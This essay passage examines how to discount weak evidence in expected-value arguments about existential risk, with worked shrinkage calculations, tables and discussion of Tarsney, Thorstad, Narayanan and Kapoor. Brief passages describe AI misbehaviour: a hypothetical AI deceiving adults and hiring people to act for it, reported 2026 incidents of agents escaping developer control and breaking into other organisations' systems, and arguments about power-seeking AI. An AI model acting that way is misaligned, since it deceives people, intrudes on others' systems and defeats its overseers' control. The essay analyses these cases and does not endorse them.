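This exceeds 10,000 only if r is below 0.000000012, or about one event every 83 million years. Such a low rate is hard to believe for a civilisation on a single planet. But if a million dollars raised the chance of survival by one in ten billion, and a hundred times as much good life existed each year, a rate of one event every 170 years would be low enough to exceed 10,000.

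The condition is much easier to meet if people settle other stars. In Tarsney's main model, they spread at a tenth of the speed of light from the year 3022, so the number of stars they reach grows with the cube of time. Reducing existential risk is then the better choice if r is below 0.000135, or about one event every 7,400 years.

Tarsney then allowed for uncertainty by assigning a one in 1,000 chance that people will settle the stars and, if they do, a one in 1,000 chance that r is no higher than one in a million. These possibilities alone make reducing existential risk about 47 times as valuable as the health programme. Adding a small chance that future people will build vast computers around stars to run happy simulated minds raises that multiple to more than 100 billion.

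Tarsney concluded that the case for longtermism is strong for someone who simply maximises expected value, but that on some reasonable assumptions it depends on fanaticism, which means letting tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes decide what to do. In the calculation that gave a factor of 47, the chance that the million dollars saves a future of that kind is about 2 × 10⁻²⁰. More optimistic assumptions would make the decisive probability about 10⁻⁸ or higher. Tarsney did not think either number was reliable.

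### Ignoring tiny probabilities

People who reject fanaticism could ignore every probability below some threshold. The mathematician Émile Borel suggested one in a million for ordinary human affairs. The philosopher Bradley Monton, who defends such a rule, has proposed 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, or one in two quadrillion. Borel's threshold would exclude both the basic 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ and Tarsney's 2 × 10⁻²⁰, while Monton's would exclude only Tarsney's.

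A threshold differs from a discount for weak evidence because it applies regardless of the evidence for a probability. Suppose astronomers had good evidence that a cheap change to a telescope would have a one in a billion chance of preventing an extinction-level impact. Borel's threshold would exclude that chance but keep a guess of one in 1,000 that had no evidence behind it.

The result also depends on how people divide up their actions. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that a billion dollars of well-chosen spending would have at least a one in 100,000 chance of preventing an existential catastrophe from AI, which is above Borel's threshold. If a million donors each gave $1,000 of that money, the chance per donor would be one in 100 billion, and each could decide that the donation was pointless. The philosopher Petra Kosonen has argued that ignoring tiny probabilities does not defeat longtermism.

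Outcomes raise the same problem as actions. In a lottery with ten quadrillion tickets, each ticket's chance of winning is below Monton's threshold, but one will win. A workable rule must specify how to group outcomes before any are ignored. Kosonen has also shown that people who ignore small probabilities can accept a series of trades that each look good to them but together are certain to leave them worse off.

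Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show that every alternative has a serious drawback. They imagine someone on their deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives a 99.9 percent chance of ten years. Each later trade also multiplies the number of years by ten and the chance of getting them by 0.999. Every trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them the person has a chance of about 2 × 10⁻²² of getting 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years.

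Someone who accepts every trade is reckless and will almost certainly die that night. To avoid this, they must at some point refuse a prize ten times as large because of a tiny reduction in the chance of winning. With Monton's threshold, they refuse after about 35,200 trades. The only alternative is to say that each ticket is better than the one before but that the last is not better than the first, which makes the tickets impossible to rank.

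Putting an upper limit on value leads to the same kind of refusal. Suppose the value of a world with n happy people is 1 − 1/n². The value rises with n but never reaches 1, so no mugger can offer enough to make up for a tiny probability. A world certain to have ten happy people is then worth 0.99, while a 90 percent chance of a world with any number of happy people, however large, and a 10 percent chance of an empty one is worth less than 0.9. A formula with a higher limit would avoid this particular result, but the same thing would happen with larger numbers.

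### Counting only people alive today

Many arguments about existential risk do not need a vast future. Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) says that people concerned about AI risk neither depend on Pascal's mugging nor use it very often. If a danger has a one in 1,000 chance of killing all eight billion people now alive, the expected number of deaths is:

0.001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000,000

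The stakes now have an upper limit, so the discount can decide whether a project is worthwhile. Suppose $1 billion would lower a risk by 1 percent of its level. For a risk of one in 1,000, this would save 80,000 lives in expectation, at $12,500 each. Tarsney quotes a GiveWell estimate of about $3,000 per life for vitamin A supplements. The next table applies the same assumption to an argument for a 10 percent risk, using the prior from the worked example of shrinkage.

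| Estimate error, in factors of ten | Mean risk after shrinkage | Expected deaths | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 800 million | $125 |
| 0.5 | 2.7% | 215 million | $460 |
| 1 | 0.4% | 30 million | $3,300 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,900 | 4.2 million | $24,000 |

If the error is half an order of magnitude, the project is a much better use of money than vitamin A. At one order of magnitude the two are about equal, and at two the project costs eight times as much per life saved. The assumption about how much the money reduces the risk matters just as much. If a billion dollars lowered the risk by 10 percent of its level, the cost in the last row would fall to $2,400.

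## Dismissing outlandish claims without a number

In the last example, the cost of saving a life ranged from $460 to $24,000, depending on the error assumed in the risk estimate. Many sceptics would refuse to do such a calculation because they think its inputs are guesses. Scott Alexander puts the chance that AI kills everyone at 25 to 30 percent. The psychologist Steven Pinker replied with the phrase "moods with decimal points", which Robbins (2026) quotes with approval in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, flatly denies that Anthropic and OpenAI can create superintelligent AI.

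People who dismiss a number sometimes still discuss the claim behind it. Pinker turned down Alexander's challenge to a public debate because he thinks competitive debates are a poor way to find the truth, but he then wrote a long reply in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026).

### Waiting for a serious argument

Thorstad is stricter about which claims he will argue against. He told Pierson and Gibert that he responds to claims defended in academic work, not to forum posts. He wrote a paper against the singularity hypothesis, the idea that AI could improve its own intelligence at an accelerating rate, because the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Chalmers had defended it in academic work. He responded to the argument that AI systems will tend to seek power after Turner and colleagues had presented two papers on it at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. But he would not discuss the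 claim that advanced AI will end the time of perils by protecting humanity from later dangers, because the longest written defence he could find was a forum comment of one or two paragraphs.

There are some good reasons for this policy. Thorstad worries, as he does with his forecasts, that readers would give his views too much weight because they expect academics to have done the research first. A critic also needs a written argument with premises to test. Without one, Thorstad said, he would only be fighting speculation with speculation.

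But journals may refuse to publish either side. Two in a row rejected Thorstad's paper on power-seeking AI, and one editor worried that even a critical article could lend the arguments legitimacy. An editor who rejects criticism for that reason will probably reject a defence too, so the claim may never get the hearing that Thorstad requires. Pierson added that these ideas already influence how people spend billions of dollars, which she thought was a good reason for philosophers to examine them. Thorstad agreed that the work matters, and does some of it on his blog, but he does not think journals should reward it. His rule may be a sensible way for scholars to use their time and reputation, but it gives little help to a funder who has to decide now.

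### Probabilities and public policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept forecasts of extinction as an academic exercise that may also help private companies, but not as a basis for public policy. They argue that if they announced an 80 percent chance of aliens landing within ten years, people would ask for their evidence, and that policymakers should ask the same of anyone forecasting extinction.

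Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to justify a probability. Insurers use records of past accidents, and their estimates might vary by about 20 percent depending on which drivers they count. Astronomers combine records with theory, using thousands of small impacts to estimate how often large asteroids strike. For extinction caused by AI, Narayanan and Kapoor think that no past event is similar enough and no theory is good enough, which leaves only the forecaster's judgement. In the forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk at 12 percent or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. The forecasters' written reasons were mostly everyday speculation, for example that AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to help computers run faster.

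A good track record may not help much. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives a figure below 1 percent. Telling them apart from their scores would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another. But a more direct test needs far fewer. Suppose someone gives a 1 percent chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens. If 1 percent had been right each time, the chance of that record would have been:

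0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

So researchers could detect a general habit of exaggerating small risks, but they could not tell whether a forecaster who passed the test was good at judging AI.

The rest of the argument is about legitimacy. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and that a forecaster's hunch is not one. They therefore place the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, and favour policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) develops this argument and sets a higher bar for measures that respond to anticipated harms, burden companies that did not cause the harm, or bypass normal lawmaking. As alternatives, they suggest better screening of synthetic DNA orders and paying experts to find security flaws in the software of hospitals and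 power grids.

A reader of the 2024 essay objected that uncertainty applies in both directions. The essay also says that restrictions on AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is itself a forecast about something that has never happened. The reader added that policies should help whether the risk is high or low. Screening DNA orders makes sense at almost any level of risk, but it might be far too little if the risk were 10 percent.

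Narayanan and Kapoor also have to choose a reference class, and they treat AI as a "normal" technology, like electricity or the internet. This choice affects their policy advice even though they attach no probability to it. *AI is not normal technology* objects that they jump from the gradual pace of AI's effects to the conclusion that AI is continuous with past technologies.

Another reader pointed out that a policymaker needs to know how much a measure would change the risk. For asteroids, the risk without any human action is a clear baseline. AI has no such baseline because companies already try to make their systems controllable as part of making a good product, so two people who both put the risk at 10 percent may be assuming very different amounts of safety work.

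### Conclusions that are speculative and fanatical

Even people who are comfortable with made-up numbers stop trusting them at some point. Violet Hour, a pseudonymous writer who belongs to the effective altruism movement, described four informal norms that its members seem to follow:

1. If something is worth doing, it is worth doing with made-up numbers.
2. Speculative reasoning is worth doing.
3. People's stated probabilities are usually accurate enough to help guide action, even on very strange subjects.
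4. A conclusion that is both speculative and fanatical is a sign that something has gone wrong.

Violet Hour calls people fanatical about a cause if they would give it all available resources even though success looks unlikely. The norms describe what effective altruists do, and Violet Hour was unsure how to justify them.

The blogger Jadagul gives a reason to doubt the third. Jadagul might put the chance that California will still be a US state in 2100 at 98 percent, and give the same figure when asked whether the United States will still exist. Together these answers leave no chance that the country survives without California. People can fix such a mistake once they notice it, but questions about the distant future have many such logical connections, and nobody can check them all.

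The fourth norm is about what Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, called "the train to Crazy Town". Someone starts by donating money for malaria nets, then decides that preventing engineered pandemics would do more good. Further reasoning suggests that the universe may be infinite and that a strange theory of choice might let them help infinitely many people. At that point most effective altruists stop following the reasoning and go back to preventing pandemics.

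Violet Hour thinks that effective altruists reject some outlandish claims because of the type of evidence behind them as well as the expected value. Suppose that in 2028 a company builds an AI with the abilities of a 15-year-old. It tricks adults into opening bank accounts and hires people to act for it before the company shuts it down. Violet Hour expects that many more effective altruists would then put everything into AI safety, even if they thought success had become less likely. This is only a hunch about how people would react, but if it is right, effective altruists already apply something like a discount for weak evidence without calculating one.

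A reader asked whether this "speculativeness discount" was a separate step after the reasoning, since common-sense priors might already lower the estimate during it. The reader thought Bayesian reasoning could justify even a separate discount, because an argument that few people have examined probably has undiscovered flaws, and a long chain of premises almost certainly contains a mistake.

Violet Hour replied that large enough stakes would overwhelm ordinary priors. Someone who doubts their own reasoning can then give the calculation some weight, in which case the stakes still dominate, or give it none. Violet Hour accepted that giving it none is sometimes right, but argued that anyone who does so has admitted that expected-value calculations should guide action only under certain conditions, and ought to state them. Violet Hour also thought that people would probably refuse to follow a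 speculative and fanatical argument even if they knew that no more evidence would ever come, so they were not just waiting for better evidence.

The reader doubted that such cases exist, because even religious claims might one day gain new support. But the reader agreed that "Bayesianism, but only when I feel like it" would not be a justification, and conceded that people sometimes refuse without a Bayesian reason.

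One can trust a calculation less as its claim grows, which falls between giving it some trust and giving it none. Karnofsky's adjustment reduced a claimed value of X to just under 1/X, so the calculation always carried some weight, but larger stakes never made it prevail. This gives the fourth norm a Bayesian basis wherever bigger claims have bigger errors. It does not justify rejecting a conclusion merely because it sounds mad.

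### Nearly worthless signals

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel doubts that people can give weak evidence as little weight as it deserves. *The Meta-Epistemic Objection to Longtermism* (2024) describes his visit to the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, where he argued that effects more than a billion years away should have no influence on our decisions. Several people there seemed to think they could estimate such effects, discount them heavily for overconfidence, and then act on the result. Schwitzgebel calls this playing the game carefully, and he advises against making such estimates at all.

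He compares estimates of the distant future to a horoscope. If someone prefers action A on ordinary evidence, a horoscope that favours A changes nothing, while one that favours B may lead them away from the better choice. A method with a tiny amount of real value is not much better. If it predicts that B will save a trillion lives and the person discounts this by a factor of 10^24, B gains a trillionth of a life, which should hardly ever change a decision. But someone who has put effort into the method will find its answer hard to forget and will be tempted to give it more weight, especially if they wanted to choose B anyway.

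The shrinkage formula can show how much room for error people have. Suppose that the true values vary around the prior with a standard deviation of 1, and that the estimate has an error of s. The correct weight for the estimate is 1/(1 + s²). If someone gives it a weight of w instead, the average squared error of their answer is:

(1 − w)² + w² × s²

Ignoring the estimate and keeping the prior gives an average squared error of 1, so using the estimate is worse than ignoring it if w is more than twice the correct weight. With the prior from the worked example and an error of two factors of ten, the correct weight is 20 percent and the limit is 40 percent. With an error of ten factors of ten, the correct weight is about 1 percent and the limit is about 2 percent.

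This supports Schwitzgebel's argument about the very distant future. The case for ignoring estimates of extinction this century is weaker, but taking one at face value would still be worse than ignoring it if its error is two orders of magnitude. Ignoring an estimate means relying on the prior, not treating the risk as zero. If the prior is poor, the estimate deserves more weight.

### Judging actions instead of probabilities

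Karnofsky also wanted people to rely less on weak probabilities, but thought they could often judge an action well without them. *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* (Karnofsky 2014) compares two chances to win $100. One depends on a fair coin toss, and the other on whether a little-known business sells shares to the public. An investor puts the probability of the share sale at 60 percent, then lowers it to 50 percent to be cautious. Both chances have an expected value of $50, but Karnofsky trusts the coin more.

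His reason is that an investor nearly always has some other way to judge a decision, such as expert opinion or their own past results. He weights each view by the inverse of its variance, as in shrinkage. Suppose that a third of the investor's past bets have paid off, which suggests a value of about $33, with an uncertainty of $10. If the uncertainty is $1 for the coin and $30 for the business, the combined values are:

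coin: (50 ÷ 1² + 33 ÷ 10²) / (1 ÷ 1² + 1 ÷ 10²) ≈ $49.80

business: (50 ÷ 30² + 33 ÷ 10²) / (1 ÷ 30² + 1 ÷ 10²) ≈ $34.70

If each bet costs $40, the investor should take the coin bet and decline the business one. The uncertainty figures are invented, but any similar figures would also favour the coin.

Karnofsky adjusted the value of the action and left the 50 percent as it was. He rejected the view, which some readers had attributed to him, that people should lower every uncertain probability. He thought people often know whether an action is wise without having useful probabilities for its outcomes. For example, someone who can buy Apple shares at half the market price should do so, even with no idea what they will cost next year.

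He was also suspicious of probabilities people derive from how they would bet. He would not offer odds of a million to one that there is no flying spaghetti monster behind his head, because he could lose so much money, but that does not mean the chance of a monster is anywhere near one in a million.

Judgement of this kind works best where people have experience, as investors do from their earlier bets. Nobody has a record of preventing extinctions. Such judgement also need not be sceptical. Karnofsky considered work on global catastrophic risks promising, partly because he believed in taking precautions against the most threatening dangers anyone can think of.

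### Comparison with a numerical discount

With a numerical discount, anyone can work out the new mean if research reduces the estimate error. Someone who calls the estimate meaningless has no figure to revise but can still change their mind. *AI as Normal Technology*, the 2025 essay in which Narayanan and Kapoor set out their general view, gave no probabilities but made predictions that could prove it wrong if they failed.

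In 2026, AI agents escaped their developers' control during tests and broke into other organisations' systems. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) wrote that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at tasks such as hacking. They kept most of their framework, and argued that the incidents supported their expectation that warning signs would appear before serious harm. They gave no numbers, so readers can tell the direction in which their views changed but not by how much. However, few participants in the forecasting tournament changed their estimates at all, even though they all gave numbers.

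Numbers are also easier for other people to check. Richard Chappell argues that people who refuse to quantify something usually end up treating it as zero without admitting it. titotal answered that some quantified analyses are only gut feelings with a number attached. Another reader replied that a gut feeling with a number is at least easier to criticise, which is true if the author shows where the number came from. A probability on its own may communicate very little. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about technology because she put the chance of doom at only 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their estimate were about a thousand times lower.

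Both approaches are easy to game. Someone could assume a large error to dismiss a 10 percent estimate, or a small one to keep it, but they have to state the assumption, and a critic can ask them to apply it to other estimates. The word "speculative" has no fixed boundary, so people can stretch it to cover whatever they already disbelieve. Thorstad's requirement of a serious venue is harder to stretch, but it lets whoever controls the venue decide which claims to dismiss.

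The harm from dismissing a true claim is harder to compare. Pierson had reminded Thorstad that the moon landings would have sounded absurd in 1750. Gibert then asked about someone in 1930 who expected new technologies to transform the world, for good or ill, and wanted to find the dangers early. Thorstad agreed that this resembles what effective altruists do now. He asked her to imagine a rich foundation during the Great Depression that locks up its grain to help people in the future while hungry people bang on the doors. He argued that the foundation would not have known what to work on, and might well have chosen eugenics, which many wealthy Americans admired at the time.

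Pierson replied that preventing the Second World War and the Holocaust would have been immensely valuable. Thorstad did not dispute this, but doubted that a foundation in 1930 would have seen the war coming or known how to stop it. His example is a good warning against using resources that could feed people to search for dangers that are hard to spot. It is less persuasive as a reason never to look, because some people do spot them. The physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of useful atomic energy in 1933, and Imagining the Digital Future's *Humans could fall so far behind future AIs or AI-augmented minds* (2026) recalls that Leo Szilard grasped the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction in the same year.

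In the earlier example, fewer than 2 percent of the warnings that careful people accepted were true, or about one true warning for every 56 false ones. Acting on the accepted warnings is worthwhile if heeding a true one does more than 56 times as much good as heeding a false one does harm. That seems likely if the true warning is about extinction and the response is a modest research programme. It seems much less likely if the response is to stop feeding people, or if false warnings lead to something as harmful as eugenics. Refusing to consider any outlandish claim ignores this difference.

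However, people can refuse to give a number and still take precautions. The measures that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend against cyberattacks and engineered diseases would offer some protection even if the worst forecasts were right.

### Scenarios, ranges and divided budgets

The long-range planners Thorstad mentioned have several methods that need few probabilities. In scenario planning, they describe several possible futures and work out what they would do in each. In robust decision-making, they look for a plan that gives acceptable results in as many of these futures as possible. In info-gap decision theory, they start from a best estimate and calculate how wrong it could be before a plan stops being good enough.

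The last method is easy to apply to the billion-dollar project that lowers a 10 percent risk by a hundredth of its level. If vitamin A supplements save a life for $3,000, the project is the better use of money as long as the true risk is above one in 240. The 10 percent estimate could be almost 24 times too high and the project would still be the better choice. A funder still has to judge whether the estimate is likely to be further off than that, but does not have to choose a prior.

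Planners have to choose their scenarios, because no plan can cope with every disaster that anyone can imagine. But if they leave out an AI takeover because it sounds outlandish, they have dismissed it without a number. People who disagree about the odds can still sometimes agree on a plan. Kapoor and others wrote *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025) with people who had written a scenario in which AI exterminates humanity in 2030. The two groups found that their policy priorities were much alike, despite fundamental disagreements about the long term.

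People can also give a range of probabilities. Thorstad notes that many philosophers would allow this when someone is very uncertain, and Violet Hour quotes the philosopher Scott Sturgeon, who thinks that fuzzy evidence justifies at best a fuzzy attitude. But a wide range may not settle whether to fund a project. If the risk lies somewhere between one in 100,000 and 10 percent, the billion-dollar project saves lives at a cost of between $125 and $1,250,000 each. A cautious funder might use the lowest risk estimate and reject the project, while a funder who most feared a catastrophe would use the highest.

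Another approach, which people in effective altruism call worldview diversification, is to divide a budget between worldviews. A worldview here is a set of beliefs and values that favours one type of project, such as health programmes with strong evidence or work on speculative risks. Suppose a funder has $1 billion, and spending half of it would have half the effect.

| How the funder spends $1 billion | Lives saved if the risk is 10% | Lives saved if the risk is 1 in 100,000 |
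|---|---|---|
| All on vitamin A | 333,000 | 333,000 |
| All on reducing the risk | 8 million | 800 |
| Half on each | 4.2 million | 167,000 |

Dividing the budget is never the best choice, but it always achieves at least half of what the best choice would. A funder who maximised expected value would put everything into one project, unless that project had diminishing returns.

Violet Hour found it hard to defend dividing the budget by arguing that it does better on average. Showing this would require a reliable way to judge how accurate the explicit estimates are, and people divide their budgets because they lack one. The table suggests a more modest defence, that dividing the budget limits the loss whichever worldview is wrong.

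Someone still has to decide how large each worldview's share should be. A funder who bases the shares on how plausible each worldview seems is making much the same judgement as someone who chooses a prior. The shares can also change quickly. Pierson and Gibert report that Open Philanthropy increased its grants for global catastrophic risks by 700 percent between 2019 and 2022, although most effective altruist funding in 2022 still went to global health and wellbeing.

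## Applying the same discount to every claim

People who discount weak evidence, whether with a formula or with a word such as "speculative", can reach almost any conclusion by discounting some claims and sparing others. Scott Alexander has called this an "isolated demand for rigor". Consistency requires one rule that gives the same discount to any two claims with the same prior and equally weak evidence. The discount can still vary between estimates, since a count of asteroids deserves a smaller one than a guess about aliens.

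### Sparing some claims

Suppose one argument gives AI a 10 percent chance of killing all eight billion people, and an equally untested argument gives it a 10 percent chance of saving a billion lives by curing diseases. At face value, the expected loss is 800 million lives, eight times the expected gain of 100 million. A sceptic who uses the prior from the worked example and assumes an error of two factors of ten reduces the probability of extinction to a mean of one in 1,900, for an expected loss of 4.2 million lives. If the sceptic doesn't discount the benefit too, the expected gain is 24 times the expected loss. Discounting both restores the ratio of eight to one, with an expected gain of about 530,000 lives.

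The sceptic could reply that the benefit deserves a higher prior, because medicine has saved many lives and no machine has caused human extinction. This is a fair answer if the sceptic also says how much higher the prior should be. Past medical progress is better evidence that AI will speed up research somewhat than that it will cure most diseases within a few years.

People can also go wrong by setting one discount for a whole subject instead of for each claim. Climate scientists have tested their models against past changes in temperature, so a forecast of moderate warming needs only a small discount. The claim that extreme warming could end humanity depends on further steps that nobody has observed, such as the failure of farming everywhere and of every attempt to adapt. Someone who discounts extinction from AI because it depends on untested steps should discount extinction from warming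 for the same reason.

The same rule applies to people who take speculative risks seriously. Someone who assigns a one in 1,000 chance to a vast and happy future cannot ignore the equally untested possibility that the future will contain more suffering than happiness.

A fair discount would probably affect both sides of the debate about AI. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast into conclusions and the premises behind them. Of 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. Within a topic, optimists and pessimists relied on a similar mix of facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. Podcast guests are not a random sample, and a similar mix of premises does not make the premises equally good. But both sides use forecasts, so a sceptic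 who objects to forecasts as such has reason to discount both.

### Weak evidence of safety

Doubt about the evidence should raise some estimates. The flawed-argument formula did this to a report's estimate of one in a billion, and shrinkage does it too. With the same prior and an error of two factors of ten, the median is:

0.8 × −5 + 0.2 × −9 = −5.8

This gives a mean of about one in 76,000, roughly 13,000 times the original estimate. Someone who thinks untested arguments about danger are typically wrong by a factor of 100 should think the same of untested arguments about safety.

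Koçak and colleagues' data include a reassuring argument from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. He expects that an AI trying to manipulate someone will have to get past that person's own AI assistant, which will be at least as smart and will work like a spam filter. He also expects breakthroughs to spread quickly through the industry, so that nobody gains a lasting advantage. These are forecasts about systems that did not exist when he made them. Because he gives more than one separate argument, his conclusion could still hold if one of them failed, but each needs the same scrutiny as a forecast of disaster.

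A lack of evidence of harm is strong evidence of safety only if someone has looked in a way that would probably have found the harm. Suppose a technology has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, and researchers run tests that never give false alarms. If the tests would detect 95 percent of dangers and find nothing, the chance of danger falls to about 0.6 percent. If they would detect only 20 percent, it falls to 8.2 percent:

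(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9) ≈ 0.082

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that governments which demand too much evidence before they regulate will systematically neglect some risks. They cite the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, when calls for more evidence delayed action and protected industry. The danger turned out to be real in both cases, so these examples do not show how often such a demand is mistaken. Casper and colleagues recommend that governments first help researchers identify and study the risks, which makes sense whichever way the evidence points.

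Reducing one probability also means raising another. Daniel Friedrich, a reader of titotal's post on the optimizer's curse, was unsure what to believe instead after cutting an estimate of the danger from AI. Friedrich pointed out that one alternative, that human-level AI is impossibly hard to build, requires a lot of confidence that the world will depart from current trends, which is an odd result for a correction meant to express modesty. The sceptic could instead predict, for example, that people will build powerful AI and manage to control it, but that forecast also has little evidence behind it.

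### The risk and the remedy

Calculating the value of a project requires estimates of the risk and of how much the project would reduce it. The evidence for the two can differ greatly, as it does for the chance of an asteroid impact and the chance of deflecting the asteroid.

The earlier project costs $1 billion and is estimated to lower a 10 percent risk by 1 percent of its level. A project can fail or make things worse, so a reasonable prior for its effect has a mean of zero. If this prior has a standard deviation of half a percentage point and the estimate has a standard error of one percentage point, the estimate gets a fifth of the weight and the effect shrinks to 0.2 percent. The table gives the cost per life saved among the eight billion people now alive.

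| | Effect of 1%, at face value | Effect shrunk to 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of 10%, at face value | $125 | $625 |
| Risk shrunk to 1 in 1,900 | $24,000 | $120,000 |

Discounting only the risk makes the project look five times as good as it should, and discounting only the effect makes it look 190 times as good. The same mistake can make a project look worse than it should if its critics discount its estimated benefits but take their own estimate of its harms at face value.

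Multiplying the two discounted figures can still give the wrong answer. Another reader of titotal's post, simon, argued that people need to estimate the risk and the effect of a project jointly. Suppose that controlling AI is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, the risk is 19 percent and the project achieves nothing. If it is easy, the risk is 1 percent and the project lowers it by a fiftieth. The average risk is 10 percent and the average effect is 1 percent, which suggests that the project removes 0.1 percentage points of risk. The true figure is a tenth of that:

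0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0001

The product of the averages is too high because the project works only where there is little risk to remove. If it worked best where the risk was highest, the product would be too low.

Simon thought that people often find it easier to set a prior for a project's success than for extinction, and that uncertainty about success was enough to rule out many longtermist projects. Organisations have long records of failed projects, although few of those projects aimed at anything like preventing extinction.

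### Counting the same doubt twice

titotal found no sign that people who estimate existential risks correct for weak evidence as GiveWell does, but accepted that some may do so informally. Someone might first think of 20 percent and then say 5 percent out of modesty. With the prior from the worked example and an error of half a factor of ten, shrinking the 20 percent gives a mean of 4.7 percent, so this person's instinct was about right. A reader who does not know about the first cut and shrinks the 5 percent again will get 1.5 percent.

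Double discounting is easy to miss in an argument with many premises. Carlsmith's first estimate of the danger from AI, about 5 percent, was the product of six probabilities. A cautious reader might lower each probability by a quarter because the premises are speculative:

0.05 × 0.75⁶ ≈ 0.009

If the reader then shrinks this result because the whole argument is speculative, assuming the same error of half a factor of ten, the mean falls to about 0.4 percent. Shrinking Carlsmith's 5 percent once would have given 1.5 percent, almost four times as much. The reader has discounted for the same weakness seven times, once for each premise and once for the conclusion.

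To avoid discounting twice for the same doubt, a reader can decide whether it applies to a premise or to the conclusion. A reader who has a specific reason to doubt a premise, such as a new experiment, should change the probability of that premise. The reader can then shrink the final estimate to allow for remaining errors, including shared bias. If the premise probabilities already include a general allowance for overconfidence, the reader should not apply it again to the conclusion. People who publish estimates could help by giving the figure they had before any such allowance.

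Discounting every premise also favours people who leave their premises unstated. Koçak and colleagues had to supply at least one missing premise for 76 percent of the conclusions in the interviews. Pessimistic conclusions averaged 5.85 premises and optimistic ones 5.47, so discounting each premise by a quarter would leave the typical pessimistic argument only about 10 percent weaker than the typical optimistic one. The gap between two individual speakers can be much larger. A critic who wants to discount by the number of premises should first write out both arguments in equal detail.

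### Splitting one risk into many

Shrinkage can give different estimates of the same danger depending on how someone divides it. Friedrich, for example, divides the danger from AI into several scenarios, including a dictatorship, a war and a machine that turns everything into computers, rather than treating it as a single number.

In the worked example, shrinking a 10 percent estimate with an error of two factors of ten towards a prior centred on one in 100,000 gave a mean of about one in 1,900. Now suppose someone splits the danger into ten scenarios that cannot occur together, each with a probability of 1 percent, and uses the same prior and error for each. The estimate for a scenario again gets a fifth of the weight, so the median is:

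0.8 × −5 + 0.2 × −2 = −4.4

The mean for each scenario is then about one in 3,000, and the ten together add up to about one in 300. The total is more than six times as high even though nobody has learned anything new about the danger, and dividing the danger into more scenarios raises the total further.

| Number of scenarios | Estimate for each | Mean for each after shrinkage | Total after shrinkage |
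|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 1,900 |
| 10 | 1% | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 300 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 1 in 4,800 | 1 in 48 |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 1 in 7,600 | 13% |

With 1,000 scenarios, the "discounted" total is higher than the original 10 percent because of the prior. The prior's mean is about one in 7,000, so applying it to each scenario gives a starting total risk of one in 700 for ten scenarios and 14 percent for 1,000.

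The repair is to set the prior on the total. The person shrinks the whole 10 percent to one in 1,900 and then divides the result among the scenarios, so each of ten equal ones gets about one in 19,000. Lowering the prior for each scenario has the same effect. If each of the ten has a prior centred on one in a million, the median for each is:

0.8 × −6 + 0.2 × −2 = −5.2

The mean for each is again about one in 19,000, and the total is one in 1,900.

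If ten teams investigate ten scenarios separately and make independent mistakes, their errors partly cancel out, so the total of their estimates should be discounted less than a single guess at the total. Splitting one guess into ten parts adds no evidence, so it does not justify a smaller discount.

A sceptic can exploit the same weakness in the other direction by merging risks. If they treat nuclear war, engineered diseases and AI as one danger called "technology", and give it the prior that suited each of them separately, their total starts at a third of what it should be. The prior should match the breadth of the claim, so that the total stays the same however the risks are grouped.

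### Choosing the discount afterwards

The result depends heavily on the assumed error, so people can choose a large error if they dislike an estimate or a small one if they like it, and find reasons for either choice.

dan.pandori, one of titotal's critics, objected to the size of the errors in the simulation, but later conceded that the case for smaller errors was weak and that the main objection was that a model with silly results is probably wrong. Reasoning backwards from a result in this way can be sound, since an estimate far from the prior is evidence of a large error. But Bayes' rule also determines how much to increase the assumed error, and it applies equally to surprisingly low estimates, so someone who looks for a larger error only when an estimate is alarming is not following it.

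Even people with no obvious stake in the answer can reach very different results from the same evidence. Horizons' *Same data, different conclusions* (2021) describes a study that gave independent analysts nearly four million words from an online forum and asked them to test two hypotheses about how gender and academic status affected the discussions. The analysts chose different methods, and some reached opposite conclusions. An analyst who knows which method gives which answer could easily choose the one that gives the answer they prefer.

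Averaging over several possible errors limits this freedom. In *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs*, Qiao (2026) tested a similar choice in a laboratory. A computer secretly picked one of two carts and one of two urns, X or Y, and drew a coloured ball from that urn. The mix of colours in each urn depended on the cart, so the same colour could be evidence for either urn. Participants stated the probability that the ball came from urn X. In half the experiment, they received more money if the urn was X, although the money did not affect the draw.

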